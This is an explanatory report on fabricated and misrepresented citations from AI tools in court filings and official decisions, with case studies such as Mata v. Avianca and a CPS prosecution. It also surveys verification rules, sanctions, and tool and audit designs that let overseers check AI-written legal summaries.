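Some of this fall will disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so about a quarter of those 944 must have been added later. The third quarter of 2026 would need only 86 late additions to match the first, although the first may grow too. Daily additions have slowed since October, which suggests that the fall is real unless Charlotin has been searching less, but its size is uncertain.

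### Why neither collection gives an error rate

Nobody knows how many AI-written citations people have filed in court, so nobody can calculate what share of them are false. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), Clio, which sells software to law firms, instead reports about 955 documented hallucination cases among roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. This ratio is a poor measure of the risk of using AI, because the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and presumably many in which nobody cited a precedent. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that no court wrote about.

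Many incidents never lead to a written decision. A study published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), based on Charlotin's American data, left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned at a hearing about hallucinations, because the court had not yet issued an opinion.

The collections also overstate the share of errors that are invented cases, because these are easier to spot than misrepresented ones. As Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out, a misrepresented case can pass a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for checking whether a case is still good law, and may go unnoticed in a quick skim.

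Suppose a thousand filings contain 40 invented cases and 120 misrepresented ones, and opponents notice 80% of the invented cases and 10% of the misrepresented ones. The courts would hear of 32 invented cases and 12 misrepresented ones. Invented cases would make up 73% of the reported errors but only 25% of the actual ones.

*A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit as saying in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. If AI systems are inventing fewer cases but still misrepresenting real ones, the number of reported cases could have fallen faster in 2026 than the number of errors. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". That fairly describes the errors courts have caught, but the database cannot show how many they have missed.

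### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case began with a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca in New York. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's motion to dismiss. According to Charlotin's entry on the case, their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

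In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named on an invented opinion. Castel imposed the sanctions largely because of how the lawyers behaved after the airline raised the problem.

The first of the four links between a statement and its record failed because the citations led to no document. The fourth also failed because nobody on the passenger's side checked them before filing. The lawyers said their limited research subscription made it hard to access federal precedents.

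The invented opinions show that anyone overseeing an AI system must get the sources it cites independently of that system. A lawyer who asked ChatGPT for a cited opinion and carefully compared it with the brief might have found no discrepancy, even though the opinion was invented.

### The Crown Prosecution Service's imaginary precedent

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, made a similar error in its own record of a decision. On 21 April 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written record referred three times to *R v J*, a 2024 Court of Appeal judgment that does not exist.

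Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) sets out the dates from the High Court's judgment. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision on 27 April. The CPS disclosed the written record to the boy's lawyers on 7 October, after they had challenged the decision in court. By 15 October the prosecutor had signed a witness statement admitting the error. The false citation therefore stood for more than five months inside the CPS, and the prosecutor admitted it within eight days of the record's disclosure to the boy's lawyers.

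The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the case did not contain the principles she had drawn from it, which moved the argument from the first link to the third, whether the source supports the statement. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it did not affect the outcome. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the boy's barrister accepted that the real question was whether the principles were wrong in law, and that the judges found they were not.

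The judgment does not mention AI. The CPS told the Guardian that the error arose from "legal research using the internet", and the newspaper understood that the search had produced an AI summary containing the fictional case. If so, the prosecutor may not have intended to use an AI tool. The CPS has a policy that restricts AI and requires human checks, but staff may not think of it when a summary appears above their search results.

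The CPS admitted citing non-existent authorities in an extradition case, the second such incident that year. Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026) identifies the case as *Tobosaru*. The errors came to light before the hearing and did not affect the result, but the judge, as quoted by Legal Futures, described them in the judgment because such an error might have had "serious consequences" in other circumstances.

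### A correction that removed only the quotation marks

In January 2026 a lawyer in Delaware filed a brief in a dispute over legal fees. The other side told the court that the brief contained fabricated citations, quotations and statements of law. The next day the lawyer admitted using AI to revise the text and filed a corrected brief. In a letter to the lawyers in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that the corrected brief had removed quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

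For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* to support the claim that people who manage a company on behalf of others almost always share its financial interests. *Perconti* is a real case about someone's use of company money for personal benefit, but it contains no such statement. The first two links held, since the citation led to a real document on a related subject, but the third was broken.

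Deleting the quotation marks made the error harder to find. A text search would have exposed the misquotation, but an overseer could find the misrepresentation that replaced it only by reading the opinion.

The lawyer then complained that the other side should have discussed the errors privately before telling the court. Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. She ordered the lawyer to explain when he had used the tool, who had entered the prompts, how staff had checked the citations, and whether he had personally read the opinions before correcting the brief. Paradata for an AI summary would record much the same details, but here the court had to reconstruct them from sworn statements months later.

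*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations, but he did not verify the authorities himself or recheck the citations afterwards. On 13 November, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. It spared the firm because the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

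Other corrections have gone wrong. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for an American campaign group filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed fabricated quotations on mistakenly filing a draft and did not disclose that they came from AI. An agency that finds a fault in a summary should therefore check the corrected version against the record as carefully as the first.

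### A court order based on cases that did not exist

In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated a trial judge's order in a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes the trial judge's order as apparently the first known ruling in which a judge sided with someone who seemed to be relying on fake AI-generated citations. The husband's lawyer had purportedly prepared the order. In the United States, the winning side commonly drafts an order for the judge to sign.

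The fictitious cases broke the first link, but the failure of the fourth was more serious because the overseer was the judge, who signed the ruling though nobody had checked its citations. The ruling would have stood if the wife had not appealed and pointed out that the cases did not exist.

In all four cases, the other side noticed the error. This is partly because courts don't write about false citations that a colleague catches before filing. Still, in Delaware and at the CPS, people on the author's own side had a chance to catch the error and missed it. A summary that stays inside an agency never reaches an opponent who could notice its errors.

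### Duties to verify, certify and disclose

Courts could punish most of these lawyers under existing rules. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules of civil procedure, and similar state rules, a signature on a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, as far as the signer knows after a reasonable inquiry. Because an invented case is not existing law, a lawyer who signs a filing that relies on one can break the rule. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, the US District Court for the District of Kansas held in February 2026 that all five of one side's lawyers had broken the rule by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities, though it released one of them from further sanctions. Will cites that case for the principle that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

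English law imposes similar requirements through lawyers' professional duties. In *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources. It listed the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible when they rely on a trainee's work. Penalties range from public admonishment to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

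The list is useful because it specifies what lawyers should check an answer against. If the duty were only to "verify" the answer, a lawyer could do so by asking a second chatbot.

Some American courts have added specific requirements:

- In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required filings to be free of AI or reviewed by a person "using print reporters or traditional legal databases", as Washington Examiner's *Lawyers embrace AI tools amid lack of uniform rules in courts* reports.
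- In 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* imposed a certification duty on one litigant who had cited false authorities.
- In 2026 a change to state court rules, apparently Florida's, required filings to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library.

These rules cover different links, and a certificate that an authority exists covers only the first. "Accurately cited" clearly covers the name and the page, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover whether the case supports the argument. The corrected Delaware brief cited a real case, so it would have passed a rule that only requires authorities to exist. The older duty under Rule 11 is broader, because misstating a real case misstates existing law.

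If a filing discloses that AI helped to write it, the opponent knows to check it more closely. Disclosure helps little if everyone uses AI and every filing carries the same statement. A prosecutor also cannot disclose the use of AI without realising that a search result is an AI summary.

Judges in England and Wales may use AI to summarise, but they must still read the underlying documents. Unlike a lawyer, a judge has no opponent to check the summary. The published judgment partly makes up for this. If the judge wrongly writes that a tenant admitted owing seven months' rent, the tenant can see the mistake and appeal. But a summary can also influence a judge without leaving a trace in the judgment, for instance by leading the judge to skim the pages that record a January payment. Of these safeguards, only reading the documents would address that problem.

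### Whether sanctions deter

The argument for sanctions is that lawyers who risk a public reprimand will take the time to check their citations. In the New York case *Ader*, the court made the side that had filed false citations pay the costs they caused. It also had its decision sent to legal ethics committees to discourage others, according to American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Publicity might deter lawyers even without a fine. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison expected the story of *Mata v. Avianca* to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake.

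Two years later Willison called that assumption naive. The database grew from 116 cases to 712 in the last seven months of 2025, while judges kept issuing fines. The Delaware lawyer almost certainly knew of the risk, since he led his firm's training on AI.

However, the growth in cases doesn't prove that sanctions failed. Far more people were using AI, so cases could have increased even if each user became more careful. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), for example, cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

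The fall in 2026 is just as ambiguous. Charlotin attributes it mostly to better models and tools. That is plausible, though Liu and colleagues found that the default free ChatGPT model of late 2025 produced more false citations than its mid-2024 predecessors. Deterrence and a shift towards errors that opponents don't notice may also have contributed. It would be more informative to compare courts that began imposing heavy sanctions with similar courts that did not.

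Fines alone give lawyers little financial reason to check citations. If checking a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600, a $2,500 fine makes the check worthwhile only if skipping it carries at least a 24% chance of being fined (600 ÷ 2,500). Damage to a lawyer's reputation is probably a much stronger incentive. But neither incentive has much effect on someone who believes that the AI's answer is right or that a colleague has already checked it.

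Sparing the Delaware firm rewards firms for adopting policies and training staff, which is sensible, but it also gives them less reason to check whether anyone follows those policies.

### People without lawyers

Most of the people in these collections represented themselves. In Lee's provisional classification, 64% of the British entries concern litigants without a lawyer, a category that also includes unrepresented companies and lawyers acting for themselves. Another 18% concern lawyers or their firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. Nearly half of the entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer.

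Self-represented litigants don't face professional discipline, but the other consequences can be severe. In 2023, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's fees and costs. Charlotin's entry for the case lists two fabricated authorities and one misrepresented document. In *Mata*, where Charlotin counts ten fabricated authorities, the lawyers and their firm shared a $5,000 fine.

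To meet a duty to verify, people also need access to the sources. Someone facing a rule like Judge Starr's would need a law library or access to a legal database, which can be expensive. The High Court's list in *Ayinde* is easier to comply with, because legislation and many judgments are free on the two official websites. In the United States, the Free Law Project, the charity behind CourtListener, offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records. Hicks, who writes for the project, notes that many people use AI because they can't get a lawyer.

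Free access helps most with invented cases. The litigant in Delaware who had to certify his use of AI had also cited real ones. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025), his motion to obtain documents from his opponent relied on *Terramar*, which was about dismissing a case and did not involve such requests. It also quoted *Deutsch*, a decision about an arrest warrant for contempt, but the judge could not find the quotation in any case from Delaware or elsewhere. He could have discovered the false quotation by searching the opinion for it. To see that *Terramar* did not support him, he would have had to read and understand a decision on court procedure, which people usually hire a lawyer to do.

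## Designs that let an overseer check a summary

Overseers spend time finding the right document, version and passage, and a well-designed tool can do most of that work. It can also make some faults impossible, so that nobody has to check for them. But no software can give a litigant the legal knowledge to see that *Terramar* is irrelevant.

### Citing a version as well as a law

A citation should still lead to the same text in ten years. Publishers make this possible with permanent identifiers. The United Kingdom's legislation website identifies the Transport Act 1985 as ukpga/1985/67 because it is chapter 67 of that year's public general Acts. EU court judgments have a European Case Law Identifier, such as ECLI:EU:C:2007:773 for *Skoma-Lux*. For legislatures that use Akoma Ntoso, an international file format for legal documents, the naming rules are in OASIS's *Committee Specifications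 for Akoma Ntoso v1.0 and Akoma Ntoso Naming Convention v1.0* (2017). Vergottini, a co-editor of the format, dates the approval of version 2.0 as a standard to October 2026.

A tool that looks up every identifier before printing a summary can block citations of nonexistent sources. It can also copy each title from the publisher's record instead of having the model write it, so that the title matches the identifier.

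The text behind a permanent identifier can change. On the British site, an Act's identifier usually redirects to the current version, so someone who follows a summary's link in 2030 may see wording that the model never received. A summary should therefore link to the version for a particular date and, if the text differs between parts of the United Kingdom, to the version for the right part.

Someone still has to choose which dated version of the law to use, and a summary can cite a version accurately but get the deadline wrong. The allotment tenant's longer appeal period applies to notices received on or after 1 March 2024. Suppose a tenant received a notice on 20 February and appealed on 10 March. The appeal was late, because this tenant had 14 days, which ran out on 5 March. But the version of section 14 in force on 10 March gives 28 days, and the rule that keeps the old period for old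 notices may appear only in the amending Act.

### Official text for AI systems

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI systems to databases and other software. It lets a summarising tool request section 14 from a publisher's database while it works, instead of relying on its training or on text a caseworker pasted in.

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO), which runs the GovInfo collection of federal documents, opened an MCP service in January 2026. According to GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, the service offers basic search and retrieval, and every AI system that makes the same request gets the same response. An overseer can therefore repeat an AI system's request and see the response it received, at least until GovInfo updates the document. The announcement mentions no signature or hash on the returned text. In July 2026 GPO still described the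 service as a public preview.

In the United Kingdom, software can fetch almost every page of the legislation website. According to the site's documentation, *Legislation API*, programs get the same content as human readers, updated at the same time. The government also runs Lex API, an experimental MCP service built on this legislation and offered for research, not production use. Some of its historical Acts are AI transcriptions of scanned documents, and nobody has independently verified the transcriptions. The service labels them, but an overseer who ignored the label could end up checking one AI output against another.

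The Government Digital Service and the National Archives are exploring how to prepare legislation and case law for AI systems. They finished the first phase in April 2026, after 40 lawyers, policymakers and engineers tried MCP at a hackathon. The Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) reports early evidence that MCP significantly improved AI outputs, but gives no figures. It says the best opportunity for government is in tools and standards for judging whether AI outputs are trustworthy, since large technology companies are already working on legal chatbots.

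Other official publishers offer less to AI systems. According to DILA's *Légifrance*, France's official site lets readers compare versions of an article and limit a search to the law in force, but the MCP services for that site and for EUR-Lex seem to come from third parties. American case law is available through CourtListener's MCP service. Whiston (2026) announced in *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* that Google's product for legal teams now includes this service. CourtListener belongs to a charity, so its copies are not official texts.

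### Saving what the model received

No official publisher seems to send AI systems signed text, so an agency has to create its own proof. If the publisher signs its files, as the EU does, the agency can download the signed file, verify it and extract the text with software. It should then store the file, the extracted text and a hash of each.

Years later, an auditor can verify the signature again, repeat the extraction and compare the result with the stored hash. A match shows that the stored text came from the official file. The agency also needs to record the version of its extraction software, because another version might treat a line break differently and produce a different hash. For a transcript, the issuing tribunal's records system has to take the place of the publisher's signature.

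These measures deal with invented sources and mismatched names. They also prevent the use of an outdated version if somebody has chosen the right date. They don't affect what the model does with the text.

### Retrieval that follows cross-references

If the drafter of section 14 had put the exception for tenants in arrears in a schedule, a search by similarity of meaning might find the section but miss the schedule, because a paragraph about unpaid rent has little in common with a question about re-letting. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) presents RefWalk, a system that follows references from one rule to another. Ju and Lee tested it on 12 Korean documents containing 718 articles. The documents range from Acts of parliament to a manual for practitioners, and most concern publicly funded research.

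The software finds the references by looking for set phrases. For example, "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" produces a link from an article of an Act to the decree. When someone asks a question, the system retrieves articles by similarity and adds those one link away. It then ranks all of them three times: against the question as asked, against a short statement of its topic and conditions, and against the two combined. An article's score depends on its best rank:

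> Score = the highest of 1 ÷ (60 + rank) across the three rankings

Suppose one article ranks 1st, 40th and 45th, and another ranks 8th all three times. RefWalk's formula scores them 1 ÷ 61 ≈ 0.0164 and 1 ÷ 68 ≈ 0.0147, so the first article comes out ahead because of its one very high rank. A more common method adds each article's three fractions, which would put the second article ahead (0.044 against 0.036). The choice of formula made little difference across all 231 questions. But on questions that required several documents or many articles, RefWalk's formula put 44.0% of the needed articles in the top ten, against 36.2% for the sum.

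Someone checking for omissions needs to know how often the system found every article a question required. RefWalk's top ten results included the complete set for 45.9% of questions, compared with 39.0% for a similarity search with ordinary re-ranking. On the hardest questions, which usually combined a condition with several documents, RefWalk found the complete set for only 6 of 57 (10.5%), though this was still the best result of the six methods compared.

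The advantage may be smaller in practice. Ju and Lee used an AI model to expand 56 official questions into the 231, and they built the answer key partly by following references, which may favour a system that does the same. On a set of questions about American health privacy rules, which have a flatter structure, nearly every method found at least 90% of the relevant rules. Ju and Lee also expect difficulties with case law, where references are less formulaic.

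A tool for statutes would have to follow references in both directions, because a schedule might contain the words "section 14(2) does not apply if ..." even though section 14 doesn't refer to the schedule. The method offers little for a hearing transcript, because witnesses seldom refer to earlier answers by number.

### Ranking passages by their effect on the answer

Sometimes the search finds the right passage but ranks it too low for the model to receive it. Elganayni and Saleh (2026), in *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, studied this with 1,116 questions about judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A standard search retrieved 50 passages per question. The paragraphs cited in the experts' answers had an average rank of 37, worse than the average of about 25 that a random order would have given.

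To rank the passages better, the researchers removed passages from the language model's input and measured how much less likely its original answer became. They trained a small ranking model to predict this drop from the question and the passage. The ranking model chose the ten best of the 50 passages, and the language model wrote its answer from those.

The experts' paragraphs moved up to an average rank of 11 or 12, depending on the language model. The share of cited sentences supported by their citations rose from 74.8% to 79.8% for Mistral-7B and from 72.8% to 75.5% for Llama-3-8B. A ranking model without the special training achieved about a third of the gain for Mistral-7B and just over half of the gain for Llama-3-8B. Re-ranking took about 80 milliseconds per question.

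One question concerned the disclosure of evidence, which falls under the right to a fair trial. Eight of the ten passages returned by the standard search were about freedom of expression and the media, and the model explained the wrong area of law. After re-ranking, the model received the right passages.

Both language models are small and old. Software judged whether the citations supported the sentences, and a lawyer might judge the gains differently. Better ranking reduced unsupported statements but hardly made the answers more complete. Mistral's answers contained 13.3% of the statements in the experts' answers before re-ranking and 13.8% after it.

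### Quotations that the model does not write

A language model can misquote a source because it generates quotations word by word, like any other text. A tool can avoid this by having software copy the words. Before the model sees the source, the software divides it into numbered passages. The model gives only a passage number, and the software prints that passage. The quotation then matches the stored text exactly, even if the model has chosen a useless passage. This is more dependable than looking for misquotations afterwards, since the GPT-5 checking agent missed about one in six of those planted in legal briefs.

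The designer has to decide how large a passage should be. In a transcript, the natural unit is a question with its answer, because an answer like "Yes, twice" means nothing alone. In a statute, it is usually the whole section, so that a rule and its exceptions stay together. The software can still highlight the most relevant words within the passage.

Numbered passages also let the tool link each sentence of the summary to an exact place in the source. But if the tribunal later inserts a missing answer on page 5 of a transcript, every number after it may shift. The link should therefore open the stored version that was numbered and show a warning if a newer one exists.

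### Tying each statement to a rule

RefWalk requires the model to fill in a form that lists each rule and, under it, the claims drawn from that rule, with no place for a claim that lacks a rule. When a model writes freely, it can add a reference at the end of a paragraph and leave the reader to guess which sentence it covers.

Ju and Lee compared answers written with and without this form, using the same retrieved articles. In the table, precision is the share of the model's citations or claims that matched the answer key, and recall is the share of the answer key that the model included.

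| | Small model, free text | Small model, form | Larger model, free text | Larger model, form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 40.0% | 57.1% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Citation recall | 51.1% | 46.5% | 56.3% | 53.6% |
| Claim precision | 31.3% | 40.9% | 36.1% | 43.2% |
| Claim recall | 49.4% | 39.6% | 51.3% | 47.4% |

With the form, both models cited fewer irrelevant articles but also left out more relevant ones. When the researchers gave the larger model the correct articles mixed with closely related ones, the form raised citation precision only from 82.3% to 85.2%, and F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 70.3% to 67.4%.

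Ju and Lee defend this trade because they consider a false citation in regulatory work far more dangerous than a missing one. For an overseer of summaries, a missing citation may well be more dangerous, because a caseworker can discover a false citation by opening it but has nothing to open when the summary leaves out the arrears exception. Ju and Lee propose future versions that adjust how strict the form is.

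The form also can't ensure that a rule supports the claims listed under it. A model could still write "A tenant who appeals may go on using the plot" under section 14(2). The form makes that misrepresentation easier to find, because the overseer knows which rule to read.

### A second model that tests support

A second model can compare each statement in a finished summary with the passage it cites. Such checkers nearly always detected when researchers substituted an unrelated case, but they often accepted the wrong page of the correct case. Zyskind's systems likewise rejected most of their own misrepresentations of cited papers when they checked those papers separately.

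These results suggest some details of the design. The checker should receive the passage and its surroundings but not the first model's explanation, which might bias its judgment. The checker should quote the words that support the statement, and ordinary software should confirm that those words are in the passage. The tool should then show the overseer the passage, not the checker's claim that the passage "expressly states" the point.

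If the summaries are mostly accurate, false alarms will outnumber real errors, so the tool could list flags on decisive facts first. A flag on a tenant's arrears, for example, needs attention before one on the hearing date.

### What a log can show about the reviewer

A log can record the source version, model, prompt, output and reviewer together. In *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)*, Yamakawa (2026) proposes a detailed log for legal AI tools. The proposal is an individual's Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It has not been adopted as a standard, and the February 2026 version expired on 28 August.

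Each entry in Yamakawa's log contains the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who altered an old entry would have to recalculate all the later ones. At the stricter levels of the scheme, an outside service also records a hash of the log every day or every hour, so the recalculated log would not match the outside record.

The stricter levels also require the entries to add up:

> Requests = answers + refusals + errors

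If a tool receives 500 requests, the log might show 480 answers, 15 refusals and 5 errors. If someone deletes an embarrassing answer, the total falls to 499 and an auditor can tell that something is missing. This check can't detect summaries that an official made in a different chatbot.

Yamakawa also measures review coverage, the share of answers that a professional has approved, changed or rejected. If lawyers reviewed 408 of the 480 answers, coverage would be 85%, which counts as good in the draft. The tool can warn users who try to export an unreviewed answer, or block the export.

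The draft recommends flagging approvals given less than ten seconds after the answer appears, to catch people who approve everything. That threshold is far too short for a summary of a long transcript, because even a one-page summary takes a minute or two to read at 250 words a minute, without opening any sources. The timer also measures elapsed time rather than reading, so a caseworker who leaves for an hour and then clicks "approve" appears to have spent that hour on the review. Yamakawa concedes that no technical mechanism can guarantee real review and rejects closer monitoring as unacceptable surveillance of professional judgment.

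At the basic level, the scheme keeps only hashes of prompts and answers, to protect lawyers' confidential communications. If somebody still had a copy of a text, an auditor could use the hash to confirm that it was unchanged. Without a copy, the auditor could not read the prompt or check whether the model omitted the January payment. A government agency should keep the text itself and restrict who can see it.

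### How many summaries to audit

Random audits estimate how many faulty summaries get through. The number that an agency needs to check depends on the error rate it expects and on how precise an estimate it wants:

> Summaries to check = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

With no idea of the rate, the safe choice is 50%, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of three percentage points:

> 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,067.1

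The agency therefore has to check 1,068 summaries. The figures assume that it picks them at random from a much larger number.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Summaries to check |
|---|---|
| Estimate the rate within 3 points, rate unknown | 1,068 |
| Estimate the rate within 3 points, rate near 22% | 733 |
| Estimate the rate within 3 points, rate near 5% | 203 |
| Rule out a rate of 1% or more, no errors found | 299 |
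| Rule out a rate of 1% or more, one error found | 473 |

With 22% of the summaries failing, the Home Office's 203 checks gave a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. That many checks would have been enough for a margin of three points if about 5% had failed.

The last two rows instead concern sample size. If 1% of summaries are faulty, the chance of finding no fault in *n* of them is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299 (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). An agency that finds one fault has not shown that the rate is too high, but it needs a larger sample to show that the rate is low enough.

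A good tool can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of 299 checks in a row without an error is only about 22%. The agency should therefore fix the sample size and the number of errors it will accept before it starts. If it keeps checking until the result looks good, the confidence figure no longer holds.

Each check in these calculations compares a whole summary with its whole source, so it covers omissions too. If checking a 50-page transcript takes about an hour, one person needs eight working weeks to do 299 checks.

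### A specification for a 50-page transcript

Take the hypothetical asylum claimant whose 50-page interview covers a quarrel over land on page 4 and a beating by the police on page 38. A one-page summary with 15 statements could follow this specification:

1. The tool saves the corrected transcript with its date and hash, and numbers each question together with its answer.
2. For each topic on a fixed list, the model selects passages before it writes anything.
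3. Every statement carries at least one passage number. The software rejects statements without one and copies the cited passages from the transcript.
4. A second model tests each statement against its passages and the ones on either side.
5. The caseworker sees the summary beside the transcript. Clicking on a statement opens the transcript at the right place.
6. The caseworker approves, changes or rejects each statement that the decision relies on.
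7. The claimant receives the summary, with its references, and can comment before the decision.
8. The log keeps the source, model version, prompt, original summary, changes, reviewer and times. An independent team compares a random sample of summaries with the full transcripts.

Suppose the model writes "The police detained the claimant twice" and cites passages 41 and 118. In passage 41, on page 12, the claimant describes a search of the family's shop and adds, "They took me to the station." In passage 118, on page 31, the interviewer asks how long the claimant was at the station, and the claimant answers, "I was there for three nights."

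Both passages exist, and the software has copied them exactly, but the claimant was describing the same detention both times. This is clear from passage 117, where the interviewer says, "Let's go back to the day of the search." A checker that saw only the two copied passages might well accept the statement, because two mentions of a police station nineteen pages apart look like two detentions.

In step 4, the second model also receives passage 117 and has a reasonable chance of rejecting the statement. If it accepts the statement, a caseworker who clicks on it sees passage 117 directly above the cited one. If the caseworker doesn't click, the claimant can still object in step 7. The mistake matters because a claimant who later mentions only one detention might seem to be changing their story.

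The caseworker changes the sentence to "The police held the claimant for three nights after searching the shop", citing passages 41, 117 and 118. The log keeps both versions, so an auditor can count both the model's misrepresentation and the caseworker's successful correction. If the caseworker had overwritten the first version, the tool would look more accurate than it was.

Step 7 may require an interpreter for the claimant, and the agency has to remove confidential information about other people beforehand. The agency should ask the claimant what is missing as well as what is wrong, because people who receive a list of statements will probably comment only on those statements.

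### When there is no passage to link to

The same summary might describe the land dispute accurately but leave out the beating on page 38, and every link would still work and every statement would still pass. One remedy is a coverage map, which marks the transcript pages that the summary cites. If the 15 statements cite 14 different pages, the map leaves the other 36 blank, including page 38.

Most of the blank pages will be harmless, and reading all 36 at a minute each would take longer than the 23 minutes that summaries saved in the Home Office's pilot. The map is more useful for spotting long gaps. If a summary cites nothing after page 31, the model may have failed to use the end of a long document.

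A more selective design gives the model a list of required topics. For an asylum interview, the list might include whom the claimant fears and why, any harm by officials, any attempt to get protection, and whether the claimant could live safely elsewhere in the country. Under each topic, the summary must either report what the claimant said, with a reference, or state that the model found nothing.

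The list turns some omissions into false statements. If the summary reads "Harm by officials: nothing found", the claimant can point to page 38, and a second model can search the transcript for contrary evidence. The list would also let auditors fail a summary for leaving out harm by officials, whereas under the Home Office's standard a summary could not fail on relevance alone.

A list of headings can't cover reasons that nobody foresaw. A claimant might fear a blood feud or a former employer, and a model filling in the headings could leave this out. Adding a heading for other reasons helps a little. An agency can also have a second model list the important facts in the transcript before it is given the summary, then compare the list with the summary. Facts that appear only in the list are possible omissions, though both models may miss the same fact.

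Few published studies seem to have tested these methods on legal transcripts, so it is unclear how many omissions the methods would catch. An agency could estimate this at fairly low cost by taking 100 sound summaries, deleting one decisive fact from each, and counting how many deletions caseworkers notice with a coverage map, with a topic list, and with neither.

### Misleading selections

A misleading excerpt is more dangerous when it is copied word for word, because it looks trustworthy. In the allotment case, the tenant said, "I owed seven months at Christmas, but I paid two of them in January." A tool that printed only the first six words would quote the tenant exactly but omit the payment, giving the council a reason to re-let the plot.

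Copying whole passages prevents this mistake, but it doesn't help if the tenant mentions the payment twenty pages later. To catch that, the second model could also search the rest of the transcript for anything that contradicts or qualifies the statement. This will produce more false alarms, so it makes most sense for the few facts that decide the case.

The interface could also mark a statement as "supported by passage 60" rather than "verified", because "verified" suggests that somebody has considered the whole record, when the software has only checked the statement against that passage.

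### Logs that nobody reads

A complete log is of little use if nobody opens it until a case reaches court. Yamakawa proposes automatic alerts when rapid approvals exceed a set share, and suggests 20% as the limit. Yamakawa argues more broadly in the draft that warnings and records discourage careless review and make it easier to detect, even if they can't prevent it.

Alerts still have to reach someone with the authority to act. An agency could decide in advance to suspend the tool, or return to checking every summary before use, if more than a set share of summaries fail an audit. The Home Office has published no such limit for its summaries, so outsiders can't tell whether 45 failures in 203 checks should have had any consequence.

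Planted errors would show how often reviewers catch mistakes, which neither approval times nor coverage can measure. The tool could occasionally alter a statement, wait for the caseworker's review, and then reveal the change before anyone could rely on it. An agency would need to tell staff about the practice and make sure no altered summary could be used in a decision.

### Whether checking costs more than it saves

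With good links, checking one statement takes perhaps a minute or two, so checking 15 would take 15 to 30 minutes. That would use up most or all of the 23 minutes saved per case in the pilot. Looking for omissions would add more time.

Caseworkers can shorten the check by covering only the statements that matter to the decision. If five of the 15 do, the check takes 5 to 10 minutes and the caseworker still saves 13 to 18 minutes. But a statement may seem unimportant only because it is wrong. If the summary described the beating as an argument with a police officer, the caseworker might not check that statement.

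A caseworker who has to read the transcript anyway, as the Home Office requires, can check the summary while reading. The caseworker keeps the summary open beside the transcript and ticks off each statement when they reach the passage it came from. This adds little time and gives the caseworker a good chance of noticing the beating on page 38. The summary then saves time only by making the transcript easier to follow and to return to later.

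Random audits take much less time per case. If each summary saves 23 minutes, an agency with 10,000 summaries saves about 3,800 hours, and auditing 299 of them takes 299 hours, or about 8% of the time saved. An agency with only 500 summaries a year would save about 190 hours, which is less than the audit takes. Even for the larger agency, an audit only estimates the error rate. If the rate is 1%, about 100 of the 10,000 summaries are faulty, and the audit will identify about three of them.
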